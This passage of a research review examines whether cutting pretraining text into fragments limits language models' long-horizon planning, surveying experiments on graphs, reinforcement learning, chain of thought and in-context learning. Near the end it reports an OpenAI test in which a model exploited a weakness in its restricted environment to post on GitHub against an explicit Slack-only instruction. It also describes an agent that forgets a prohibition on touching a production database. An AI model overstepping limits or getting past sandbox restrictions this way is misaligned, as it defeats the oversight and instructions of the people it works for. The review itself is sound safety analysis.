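This last finding matters most for structure removal. Without any training on paths, the tip of an arm and its first node still had similar embeddings, although they never appeared together in the data. The effect was stronger in Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design. But the model had not been trained to use its map of the graph. When the researchers fine-tuned the edge-trained transformer on the first steps of some paths, it briefly reached high accuracy on unseen paths, then its performance collapsed. They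 attribute the collapse to the damage that fine-tuning can do to stored knowledge. Mixing edges and paths throughout training gave stable results.

A developer who removed every long sequence might therefore leave a model with much of the information needed for long plans but little practice using it. It is unclear how much practice the model would need, since three quarters of the arms provides many examples.

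On the large star graphs, the result also depended on training data that included each edge in both directions. Models did badly with forward edges alone, probably because a model that learns "b follows a" often can't recall what comes before b. On small graphs, a map formed without the reversed edges. Ordinary text may supply some of the reversed links, since writers describe a step both by what follows it and by what it requires. The researchers also sped up learning by inserting pause tokens, which have no meaning but give the model extra computation before it answers.

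### Why the two results differ

Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the *ALPINE* models failed because they were trained only on paths and did not memorise the edges separately. Zhong and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this explanation, because accuracy fell even though every edge was in the training data. But those edges ran in only one direction, and reversed edges were essential on the large star graphs.

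The slope argument can't settle the question because it applies to a simplified model in which the embeddings are fixed and all nodes are equally far apart, so a map can't form. The full *ALPINE* models could adjust their embeddings, but they still had trouble joining paths.

The shape of the graph probably matters as well. In a star with separate arms, the node closest to the target is always the right choice. Choosing the closest node would also work in the example with the dead end, since b is three steps from e and x is five. But suppose the graph also had a node y, with one edge from a to y and another from e to y. A model that relied on closeness could easily choose y because it is right next to e on the map, even though no path leads from y to e. Random directed graphs contain many nodes like y, and real plans involve similar cases. For example, a victory parade is closely connected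 with winning a war, but holding one doesn't help to win it.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tested models on a harder graph, in which every node along an arm splits into two branches. The models still did better than chance, but they had much more trouble reaching targets in branches where they had trained on no paths than reaching new targets in branches where they had trained on some.

Training on intact sequences doesn't guarantee that a model learns to plan either. In an earlier version of the star task, the model sees a new graph in every example, with all its edges listed in the context window. Each training example includes the complete path, yet next-token training fails even on tiny graphs. The model quickly learns to predict each later node by finding the edge that leads from the previous one. Those predictions then require no planning, so they no longer help the model learn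 the difficult first step, and it picks an arm at random.

### Predicting more than one token ahead

Some developers, including Meta and DeepSeek, have used multi-token prediction, which trains models to predict several future tokens at once. Zhong and colleagues analysed whether this helps models join paths. Their models predicted two or three tokens ahead during training but wrote one token at a time when tested.

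Suppose the earlier example also has edges f→g and g→c, and that the training data include the path f, g, c, d, e. At f, with target e, the model has to predict c as the node two steps ahead. It does this through an extra component, the transfer layer, which learns which nodes come directly before which others. From the path a, b, c, this layer has learned that b leads to c, just as g does. Training to predict c can therefore raise the scores of both g and b for target e. A higher score for b would favor choosing b over x on the way from a to e, even though b never appeared on a path to e in the training data.

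The same process can also raise M(f, b), which suggests an edge from f to b that doesn't exist. Zhong and colleagues found that these false edges were much weaker than the true ones.

The table shows the percentage of correct paths by the number of steps from the start to the nearest node that led to the target in the training data. The improved versions give the transfer layer the true next token during training and add six layers to it.

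| Training method | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two tokens, Meta's design | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two tokens, DeepSeek's design | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
| Three tokens, Meta's design | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
| Two tokens, improved | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |
| Three tokens, improved | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

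The improved versions gained about 9 points at two steps and 13 to 14 points at three or more, but they still failed on most of the hardest pairs. Meta's and DeepSeek's designs helped less, and Meta's three-token version did slightly worse than ordinary training at two steps.

The gains also depend on the size of the model. On graphs of 300 nodes, with embeddings of 120 numbers, plain two-token prediction scored 50.1% at two steps and next-token training scored 56.2%. With embeddings of 320 numbers, two-token prediction did slightly better, at 57.5% against 55.9%. On Blocksworld, the improved two-token version raised accuracy from 45.6% to 52.8% with the smallest training set and from 77.9% to 85.7% with the largest.

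Multi-token prediction needs only two or three tokens of future text, so it works even within very short chunks. A developer who cut up documents to limit a model's planning could weaken that limit by using multi-token prediction to make training more efficient.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning changes the limit more fundamentally, because the model generates its own training sequences and receives rewards for good ones. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by most of the *ALPINE* team, compares reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which a model learns to predict given examples.

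They proved that a model with ideal supervised training chooses each next node as often as that node followed the same current node and target in the data. If a current node and target never occurred together, as with a and e in the dead-end example, the data don't constrain the model's choice.

Suppose the model now tries to get from a to e and is rewarded for a valid path. Some attempts will go to x and get no reward. Others will go to b and may continue to e. When one does, the sequence a, b, c, d, e becomes training data, although no document contained it. Wang and colleagues showed that the simplest version of policy gradient, a common form of reinforcement learning, is equivalent to supervised training on the correct paths the model finds. Its advantage comes from exploration, which adds paths that were missing from the original data.

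In the experiments, policy gradient improved accuracy on pairs of nodes that appeared in neither the supervised training nor the reinforcement learning. More supervised training on the original paths made accuracy worse. But with policy gradient, the model gradually settled on a single path for each training pair, even after it had reached 100% accuracy on those pairs, and its accuracy on new pairs then declined. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved variety but limited the improvement.

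Another method, Q-learning, can recover the missing reachability directly. It estimates the value of each step as

value of a step = immediate reward + value of the best step after it.

Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for any move that did not follow an edge. In the dead-end example, the step from d to e is worth 1. The step from c to d is also worth 1, because the best step after it is worth 1, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier step, back to the one from a to b. The step from a to x is worth 0, because from x the model can reach e only by making an illegal move, whose penalty cancels the reward.

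In the limit, the value of moving from i to k with target t (where k is not itself the target) becomes

A(i, k) + R(t, k) − 1,

with the true adjacency and reachability in place of the observed ones. A step that satisfies the path-finding rule is therefore worth 1, and every other step is worth 0 or less. Each update passes information back by only one step, but repeated updates join the fragments. In the experiments, Q-learning with these rewards was considerably more accurate on new pairs than policy gradient.

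The proof requires the model to keep trying every combination of target, current node and next node. A graph of 100 nodes has a million such combinations, which is manageable, but a model could not do the same for all the situations that text can describe. The rewards also have to be based on individual steps. When Wang and colleagues rewarded Q-learning only for a complete valid path, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

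Removing structure from pretraining data does nothing to stop a model from later learning long plans by trial and error or from records of agents completing long tasks.

### From graphs to natural text

These experiments make it plausible that fragment training weakens planning, but natural text differs from graphs in ways that could make the effect larger or smaller.

In a graph, a node has the same name wherever it appears, so it is easy to see that two paths meet at c. In text, one document may end with "the mixture has cooled" and another begin with "take the solution at room temperature". A model has to recognise that these describe the same situation before it can join the two documents. On the other hand, a single sentence in a summary can state that b eventually leads to e.

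Every *ALPINE* sequence also includes its target at the start. A chunk from the middle of a long document often omits the document's final goal, so a model trained on such chunks would get less training in choosing steps to suit a goal.

Cuts can also remove individual links, whereas Zhong and colleagues kept every edge. If a procedure appears only once in the training data, a link that falls across a cut may be missing or incomplete.

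In the graph experiments, the model mostly finds routes through one fixed graph that it has memorised. An agent planning an unfamiliar task has to work out much of the graph as it goes, and none of these experiments shows whether training on fragments prevents a model from learning to do that. The models were also small and trained from scratch.

The evidence closest to natural text comes from questions that join two facts, such as "What is the calling code of the birthplace of Frida Kahlo?" A model may have learned the birthplace from one document and the calling code from another. According to Noroozizadeh and colleagues, models have had limited or mixed success at answering such questions without writing out the intermediate step. Models have succeeded with artificial facts, but only with huge amounts of data, very long training or a gradual progression from easy to hard examples. Noroozizadeh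 and colleagues think it is far from certain that their maps will extend to natural language.

If the *ALPINE* limit carries over, structure removal would protect against some dangerous tasks much better than others. A plan might have ten forks, each with two plausible options, only one of which leads to the goal. A model that guesses at every fork would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, unless it can write out and compare routes before choosing one. A laboratory protocol in which each step determines the next has no forks, so a model could follow it from start to finish using only links between neighbouring steps.

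## Can step-by-step reasoning join the fragments?

A model that writes out intermediate steps can often connect facts it never saw together. In the clearest experiment, it learned to do so faster from small pieces of data than from complete ones, but the pieces had to keep closely related things together. In most of these experiments, the researchers also supplied a goal or a plan, which a real agent might have to find for itself.

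### Reasoning through a missing link

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why these steps help, since they give the model no new information about the world. They argue that the steps help because training text is local. An encyclopedia article on France names its capital, and the article on Paris describes the city's climate, but neither is likely to connect France directly to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then use what it learned from the article on Paris.

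They studied this with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Take a chain of three variables, A → B → C, where A is whether there was frost overnight, B is whether the road is icy, and C is whether the school bus is late. If frost affects the bus only through ice on the road, then

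P(C|A) = sum over B of P(C|B) × P(B|A).

Suppose frost makes the road icy 80% of the time, and the bus is late on 70% of icy days and 10% of other days. After a frost, the chance of a late bus is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Someone with one set of records about frost and ice, and another about ice and buses, could work this out even if no record covers both frost and buses.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a similar result for longer chains, under some technical conditions. They assumed that a model sees only neighbouring pairs of variables, and that its training also pulls it slightly towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, nothing counteracts this pull, so a direct answer is a uniform guess. An estimate that goes through the variables in between is, on average,

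w × true probability + (1 − w) × uniform guess,

where w lies between 0 and 1. The squared error of that average is (1 − w)² times the squared error of the direct answer. Because w is a product with one factor for each link, the advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer. If every link contributes a factor of 0.9, the squared error is about 4% of the direct answer's for a chain of two links, but 42% for a chain of ten.

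### A hundred variables, a few at a time

The experiments used networks of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with 100 randomly placed arrows. For each of ten networks, Prystawski and colleagues generated a million training samples. To make a sample, they picked a variable at random, took all the variables within a few links of it, and dropped about a fifth of them. They listed the rest in random order with their values, as in "X42=1", and put the name of the last one at the top as the target. In each network, they also kept 25 pairs of strongly related variables that were not direct neighbours from appearing in the same sample.

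The model was a small GPT-2 with about 33 million parameters, trained from scratch on 921.6 million tokens of this data. Each training window held several samples, each drawn independently from the network, so the values in one gave no information about those in another.

The model had to estimate the probability of one variable in a separated pair, given the value of the other. In direct prediction, it answered immediately. In free generation, it wrote variables and values of its own choice until it reached the target. In scaffolded generation, the researchers chose the connecting variables and the model filled in their values. They averaged free and scaffolded generation over ten attempts, because a single chain of guessed values can easily be misleading. With one or two attempts, both methods did worse than direct prediction.

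With local samples, free generation matched the true probabilities very closely after about 120 million training tokens. Direct prediction improved quickly and then levelled off at a much larger error. Writing down values for irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit came from the connecting variables rather than the extra computation. In 70% of cases, the variables the model chose accounted for all of one variable's influence on the other. The model was almost as accurate with its own choices as with the researchers' choices.

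The researchers also trained a model on samples that contained all the variables, including the pairs they had previously separated. Direct prediction then needed about 650 million tokens to match the accuracy that free generation reached with about 200 million tokens of local samples, although it could eventually do better. In this setting, cutting the data into pieces helped the model learn the short links quickly, and it could still relate distant variables by connecting those links through written reasoning.

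### What did destroy the ability

Prystawski and colleagues also trained models on samples that grouped the wrong variables. The values came from one network, but a different network with the same variable names determined which variables appeared together, so the variables in a typical sample were only weakly related. After this training, intermediate steps no longer led to accurate estimates. The models mostly gave the target's overall frequency, regardless of the other variable's value.

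A simpler test shows why. In it, models directly predicted strongly related variables that the researchers had not deliberately separated. The ranges in the table cover two ways of choosing neighbourhood size.

| What each training sample contained | Mean squared error against the true probability | Mean squared distance from the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all the variables | 0.013 | 0.080 |
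| Neighbours in the true network | 0.003–0.004 | 0.112–0.114 |
| Neighbours in a different network | 0.052–0.056 | 0.033–0.047 |

The typical error, after taking square roots, was about 0.06 for models trained on true neighbours and 0.23 for models trained on false ones. The models trained on false neighbours had no reliable steps to chain together. Breaking up local relations caused the harm, while removing distant ones did little harm to a model that could reason in writing.

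A developer wants to remove long-range skills and keep short-range ones, but the only treatment here that stopped models from joining facts also stopped them from learning many of the facts. Cutting a document into contiguous chunks resembles the samples of true neighbours, because related statements tend to be close together. Scattering single sentences across a collection is closer to grouping false neighbours, and would probably damage ordinary knowledge too. Krishna and colleagues saw scores drop after separating sentence pairs, which supports this.

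However, the experiment tests only part of what a long task requires. The separated variables were strongly related, so they were probably only a few links apart. Mistakes also matter less in estimating a probability than in carrying out a plan. In free generation, an irrelevant variable does almost no harm, because the model keeps writing until it reaches the target. The models in *ALPINE* also wrote out their steps, but they still took wrong turns that they could not undo.

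### When the prompt supplies the order

Order matters more in a task from *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025). The task linked letters into chains by fixed arithmetic rules, so B might always be A plus 1, and C always B plus 2. Each training sequence contained a short stretch of a chain mixed with irrelevant letters, as in "A=100, Z=3, B=101, H=1". In the test, small GPT-2-style models had to write out a whole chain of 5, 10 or 15 letters.

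Without an example in the prompt, the models almost never produced the right letters in the right order, but they calculated nearly every value correctly when given the steps before it. Adding one worked example of the complete chain, with different numbers, sharply raised their accuracy. The models had learned the individual rules from fragments and could copy the order from the prompt.

This worked only if the fragments were long enough compared with the chain. Accuracy stayed low when a fragment covered less than 0.3 of the chain, and it approached 100% at about 0.3. Larger GPT-2 models, with up to 36 layers, showed the same pattern. The same threshold probably doesn't apply to natural text, but it suggests how much chunk length could matter. In a ten-step procedure with 300 tokens per step, the threshold would be three steps. A chunk of 2,048 tokens holds about seven steps, while a chunk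 of 512 tokens holds fewer than two.

Even short chunks would then protect only against a user who doesn't know the order of the steps. An outline in the prompt or a protocol the model finds online could provide that order.

### How much recent text does a step need?

Short pieces of text are enough to teach a model long reasoning if each step depends only on what came just before. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) formalizes this with a graph. If the next token depends only on the last c tokens, every stretch of c tokens is a point in the graph, every possible next token is a link to another point, and a complete solution is a path. A model that has learned all the links can follow paths that were not in its training data.

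They proved that the paths needed for training can be far shorter than the paths a model can then follow. For one family of graphs with a vocabulary of V tokens,

longest path ≥ c(V − 2m + 1), while paths of at most 2c + 1 steps cover every link,

where m is a small whole number that depends on how many starting and ending points the graph has. With c = 4, V = 100 and m = 2, paths of at most 9 steps cover every link in a graph whose longest path has at least 388. In experiments on artificial graphs, small models trained on short paths also gave reasonable probabilities to much longer ones.

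Real solutions meet this condition only if they keep restating the current state of the problem. Nadgir and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 50,000 worked solutions to simple equations. When the solutions wrote out the current equation after every operation, the model solved 97.3% of new problems. When they listed only the operations, such as "divide both sides by 2", it solved 58.7%, hardly more than the 56.4% it solved when trained to answer immediately.

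Cutting up documents would therefore do the least damage to texts that regularly restate their progress, as many worked solutions and lab notebooks do, and more to texts where a step depends on something stated many pages earlier and never repeated. But even with all the local steps, the model that restated every equation became much less accurate on problems with more than 12 operations, the maximum in its training data.

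Larger models can reason at length with access to only a little recent text. Nadgir and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B to the question and its own most recent tokens. On MATH-500, it kept 75% of its usual accuracy with just the last 400 tokens, although correct solutions normally ran to more than 4,000 tokens. With 400 randomly chosen earlier tokens instead, it kept only 2%. However, the researchers imposed this limit after training, so Qwen3 may have learned to reason from long, intact solutions.

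Some evidence suggests that real training data covers individual steps better than whole solutions. *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) measured how closely reasoning resembled its training data, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Single steps scored 0.935 and complete solutions scored 0.760. Models that solve new problems may therefore already depend on recombining familiar steps.

### Hidden facts in separate examples

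Models can also combine separate examples without writing out the steps. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases in which a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that does not appear in its context window. Some of that reasoning may happen during training.

A developer who deletes a dangerous fact from training data may leave hints to it in other documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can piece together such hints. In one task, they replaced the names of five famous cities with codes such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short examples, most of which gave the distance or direction between a coded city and a known city. They left out known cities within 2,000 km of the coded city and added random errors to the distances, so the model had to combine many examples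 to locate a city.

Ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the correct local food in a list of five that included foods from neighbouring countries, although none of the examples mentioned food. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on this task and the three others that both attempted. With up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 did no better than its baseline.

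The ability was unreliable outside simple cases. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities because GPT-3.5 tended to mistake lesser-known cities for famous ones, such as answering Istanbul when the evidence pointed to Ankara. When they trained models on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions, the models could often define a single function but were only slightly better than the baseline at combining two. The researchers concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way.

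Later results are mixed, and none comes from directly repeating the city task in a current frontier model. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, one of which always answered in German. They then showed the models examples of a chatbot's behaviour and asked for its name. Only GPT-4o succeeded, and only for the German-speaking chatbot.

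Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that the same mechanism produces both correct and false inferences in five language models. The models associated concepts from their training data whether or not one caused the other. A model that joins fragments this way may also join fragments that don't belong together, which would seriously weaken a long plan.

All these models had finished ordinary pretraining before the researchers gave them the separate examples. GPT-3.5 had already learned where the world's cities were, so it only had to match a code to one of those locations. A model pretrained entirely on fragments might learn the locations less well. Still, GPT-3.5 combined related evidence even though it was split across separate examples.

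### Long tasks as a series of reliable steps

On a rival account of long-horizon skill, long-range training hardly matters. This account is based on the formula introduced earlier, which assumes independent errors and makes success depend only on the accuracy of each step and the number of steps. A model trained on fragments could then carry out long tasks if its individual steps were accurate and something kept track of the plan.

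Sinha and colleagues provide some direct support. In their running-total task, Gemma3-12B kept an accurate total for longer when its context included only the most recent turns than when it included the full history. The shorter context still held the latest total, which is all the next step needs from the history, and it contained fewer of the model's own mistakes. Writing out the steps helped far more than sampling many answers and taking the most common one. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers in a single turn, while R1, a version trained to reason in writing, managed more than 100.

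Errors are not independent in practice. Sinha and colleagues showed this by editing the history that a model saw before its 100th turn. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when every earlier answer was correct, but their accuracy fell as the history contained more errors. The researchers also examined records of failed agents on three benchmarks that were more realistic, and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures followed a similar pattern. The simple formula can therefore overestimate how long a model will last once it starts making mistakes. It can also underestimate how long a model will last, because it assumes that a single error ruins the task, and many real errors are easy to correct.

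Structure removal could also work by making each step less reliable. Suppose training on fragments raised the error rate per step from 0.1% to 1%. Scores on a test of short questions would barely change, but by the formula, the number of steps that the model has an even chance of completing would fall from 693 to 69. The model would be much worse at long tasks without having lost any particular ability to plan.

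Such a loss would be easy to reverse, because a check that corrected nine errors in ten would restore the longer horizon. Asking models to check their own totals had mixed results in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, but programmers can often run tests that detect errors more reliably. The error rate might also fall rather than rise. Models pretrained on short windows often did better on ordinary short tasks, and if they also made fewer mistakes per step, cutting up their training documents could lengthen the tasks they can carry out.

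These results concern only execution, so a model that had never learned to choose between branches of a plan would still need directions from a person, a document or another model. Those directions may be easy to find for a dangerous task with a published procedure.

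## Can one kind of structure be removed without harming other skills?

Nobody seems to have tested this for planning or any other long-horizon skill. The closest experiments are on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Researchers roughly halved this ability in small models by disrupting one kind of pattern in the training text, but the models could still learn the same tasks by fine-tuning. Cutting up documents is much less selective and would probably also weaken a model's ability to follow its context, including safety instructions.

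### Measuring selectivity

Selectivity is how much of the targeted skill a model loses compared with its loss in other skills. To measure it, a developer trains two models of the same design with the same amount of computation, one on intact text and one on altered text, and gives both the same tests. For each test,

share lost = (intact score − altered score) / (intact score − chance score),

selectivity = share lost on the targeted test / share lost on the other tests.

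The chance score matters because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. The table uses invented scores.

| Training text (invented scores) | Planning test, chance 0% | General test, chance 25% | Planning lost | General ability lost | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 60% | 65% | | | |
| Altered by method A | 30% | 63% | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Altered by method B | 30% | 45% | 50% | 50% | 1 |

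Method B just makes the model worse overall, which a developer could do with less compute by stopping training early. But a developer who ran only the planning test would think the two methods equally good, because both halve the planning score.

Even a high ratio can be misleading when the planning test has many steps, because small errors add up. If accuracy per step falls from 99% to 98% and errors are independent, the success rate on a 50-step task falls from about 61% to 36%. The selectivity would then be about 40, even if planning itself were undamaged. To check for this, the developer could train a third model on intact text and stop when its general scores match those of the altered model. If the altered model still plans worse than the third model, the missing structure is the likely reason.

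The planning test also has to measure planning. In their survey of AI agents, Chen and colleagues note that a growing share of research finds that existing benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to, and that it is hard to separate a model's reliability from its harness's. All the models in a comparison would need the same harness. It would also be worth testing them without one, since a harness that keeps good notes could hide a loss of planning ability.

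### Disrupting the patterns behind in-context learning

A prompt for in-context learning might pair "fly" with "flew" and "sing" with "sang", then give "take", which the model should follow with "took". Ordinary text rarely contains such lists. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) proposed that models learn this skill from parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases that follow similar templates within one context window. A medical article, for example, might mention mortality rates "in 2015" and, a few lines later, infant mortality "in 2013".

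To find these pairs, they checked whether learning one phrase helped a model predict the other. They trained GPT-2 for a single step on the earlier phrase and calculated

strength = ln p(last token of the later phrase, after the step) − ln p(the same token, before the step).

A large increase suggests that the two phrases pose much the same prediction problem. Testing every pair separately would have taken too long, so the researchers trained on 128 earlier phrases at a time. The resulting strengths correlated at 0.71 with those from separate training steps.

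They then replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, and continued pretraining four GPT-2 models on this text. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random places. The nine test tasks included changing verb tense, recognising synonyms and copying a phrase. Disrupting parallel structures lowered in-context accuracy by 51.1% on average, compared with 1.5% for the random control.

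Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 examples of each task to check whether the models had lost all ability to do the tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | In-context accuracy above chance, clean text | In-context accuracy above chance, patterns disrupted | Accuracy after fine-tuning, random control | Accuracy after fine-tuning, patterns disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 17.3 | 5.1 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
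| 345 million | 34.8 | 16.7 | 54.0 | 53.9 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 24.3 | 60.0 | 59.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 24.0 | 62.1 | 62.4 |

The fine-tuned scores are almost identical, so the models had mainly lost the ability to work out the task from the prompt. This is good evidence that the loss was selective, though it covers only these nine simple tasks and not reading or general knowledge. The effect was also weaker in larger models. The smallest model lost 71% of its in-context accuracy, and the two largest lost 37% to 38%.

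Chen and colleagues also disrupted tokens that depended on distant text but were not part of parallel structures. This lowered in-context accuracy by only 17.5%. Some kinds of link to distant text can therefore matter more than others for a given skill, and selective removal requires such differences.

Less encouragingly, accuracy on the copying task fell by 81.8% when they disrupted other parallel structures but left exact repetitions alone, even though one would expect a model to learn copying from repetitions. Models evidently generalise from one kind of pattern to another, so removing one kind can damage a skill that seems to depend on a different one.

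The method also differs from structure removal because it replaces words instead of moving them. The model was penalised for continuing a pattern correctly whenever a random token had replaced the right one, so it may have learned to suppress a skill it already had. Cutting up the documents would be far less precise. The phrases in a parallel structure were 343 tokens apart on average. By the earlier formula for random cuts, a pair at that distance stays together 83% of the time in chunks of 2,048 tokens and 33% in chunks of 512. A developer would need very short chunks to separate most of these pairs, and those chunks would also break every other kind of link of the same length.

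### Leaving the text alone and changing what counts

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on intact documents, but changed which predictions counted towards the loss. When a pair of neighbouring tokens recurred within a window, the prediction of the second token did not count. For example, once a window had contained "Harry Potter", training no longer rewarded the model for predicting "Potter" after "Harry". This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

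By the end of training, the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's. On 34 tasks that called for a new answer, such as naming a country's capital after seeing other countries with theirs, it scored 19.5% and the ordinary model scored 20.6%. Some prompts contained the right answer among their examples, which helps a model that copies. When the researchers removed those examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%.

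For the first 5,000 training steps, they also ran a control model that ignored as many tokens as the model that ignored repeated pairs, but chosen at random. Accuracy at repeating random sequences was then 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for the control, and 13.3% for the model that ignored repeated pairs. The drop in accuracy was therefore caused by the choice of tokens, not the smaller amount of training.

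Perplexity can exaggerate the harm from losing a common skill, as it does for this selective change. At the same point, the average loss on ordinary text was 2.67 for the ordinary model and 3.76 for the altered one, or perplexities of about 14 and 43. Ordinary text is full of repeated names and phrases, which the altered model predicted poorly. At sampled positions that copying could not have predicted, it had a lower loss than the ordinary model. Perplexity can also hide the loss of a rare skill, as in the example of the detective novel.

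A developer could try the same approach on planning by leaving documents whole and ignoring the tokens that depend on distant text. LongPPL's method for selecting key tokens might be a starting point, but it favors tokens that a model can look up, so it might remove retrieval and leave planning in place.

### A trade-off with memory

Weakening one skill can strengthen another. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied how the clustering of training examples affects learning. Natural text is bursty, meaning a word tends to appear several times close together and then not again for a long time. For example, a rare surname may occur thirty times in one article and nowhere else in a collection.

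The researchers trained a small transformer on images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character whose label the model had to predict. In bursty sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times, so the model could find its label in the context. In the other sequences, they drew the characters at random from about 1,600 kinds, so the model usually had to remember the label from earlier training.

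They then tested the two abilities separately. For in-context learning, the model saw four examples each of two new characters with arbitrary labels and had to label another example. For memory, it had to label a familiar character that did not appear in the context. A higher share of bursty sequences in training improved in-context learning but worsened memory. Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effects.

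Filling a long window with short chunks from unrelated documents makes the text less bursty. If language models behave like this one, they would then learn less from context and remember more, which fits Uzunoglu and colleagues' suggestion that models with less useful context store more facts. The trade-off may be milder in real text. When a few characters were very common and most were rare, as words are in natural language, the model learned from context and also remembered the common characters, but it never memorised the rare ones.

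### What breaking links might cost

Researchers have also done the opposite, adding links within a window by filling it with related documents. In *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024; not the Zhao and colleagues who interleaved documents) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens. One model received random documents in each window, and another received documents with similar words.

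Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Pretraining*, did much the same with models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on about 300 billion tokens. They changed only the order of the documents. They linked each document to those closest to it in meaning, traced a path that visited every document once, and cut the path into windows of 8,192 tokens.

*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* offers more direct evidence, because best-fit packing keeps links within documents intact instead of adding links between them. The table shows relative changes, and its first and third rows are for 2,048-token windows.

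| Comparison | In-context learning | Reading and use of context | Following the context against memory | Recall without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related against random documents, Zhao and colleagues | +11.6% | +7.2% | Not tested | +9.8% |
| Related against random documents, Shi and colleagues | +8% | +15% | +16% | 0% to −3% |
| Fewer against more broken documents, *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* | Not tested | +4.7% | +12% to +17% | +0.3% |

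Zhao and colleagues found that recall improved by only one point, from 10.3% to 11.3% of questions answered correctly. Shi and colleagues found no gain on one set of questions and a small loss on another, and suggest that their model memorised less. Their largest improvement came on questions that require combining several documents, where the score rose from 10.5 to 21.9.

If breaking links harms a model roughly as much as adding them helps, a developer who cuts up documents might reduce a model's in-context learning and reading ability by around a tenth, and its recall by less. This is an inference from the gains above, and the real figure could be higher or lower. Links inside a document are usually stronger than links between two documents on the same subject, so breaking them could do more damage.

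But some of the gain from related documents comes from avoiding the distraction of unrelated text, rather than from learning links. When Zhao and colleagues kept random documents in each window and blocked attention between them, the model scored 70.5% on in-context learning, almost the same as the 70.9% it reached with related documents, and slightly higher on recall. A developer could avoid that part of the performance loss by blocking attention between chunks. The Apple group's experiment also shows that cutting documents can raise scores on ordinary short tests.

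The evidence is most consistent for tests in which the context contradicts what a model has memorized. In one test, the model must end a familiar saying with an unfamiliar word, and best-fit packing raised accuracy from 35.6% to 41.6%. The models also followed a request for a three-sentence summary better, writing 3.1 sentences on average instead of 4.9. In code, the share of programs that used a name without defining it fell from 5.1% to 2.4% on one test and from 9.5% to 4.0% on another. Breaking more documents on purpose would presumably worsen all of these results.

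*Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* illustrates the cause with a simple random process. The first token is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every later token independently matches it with probability p, which is more than one half. A model trained on sequences without the first token makes worse predictions even with unlimited data. This disadvantage soon disappears if p is high, because the next few tokens reveal the missing one, but it lasts much longer if p is close to one half. This supports the earlier point that cuts do the least harm to documents that regularly repeat important information.

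### Safety skills that need a long context

Following a user's restrictions over a long task is itself a long-horizon skill. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model, in limited internal use, that was built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. It gives no figures for this effect, so its size is unclear.

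A model trained on fragments might therefore forget a prohibition as easily as a plan. Suppose a user tells an agent at the start of a task not to touch the production database. Three hours later, the agent needs only the last few error messages to see that changing the database would fix the problem. To leave the database alone, it has to use the instruction from the start of the task. If structure removal weakens the use of distant text more than skill at single steps, the agent could become less safe even as it becomes worse at long projects. A harness could reduce this risk by repeating the restrictions at every step, but repeating a harmful plan at every step would also help the agent follow it.

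Another incident at OpenAI shows why a developer might accept some of this harm. During a test, the company told its model to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment so it could submit them there. Earlier models had given up. Less persistence would have prevented this incident, although OpenAI doesn't say whether the model had forgotten the Slack instruction or ignored it.

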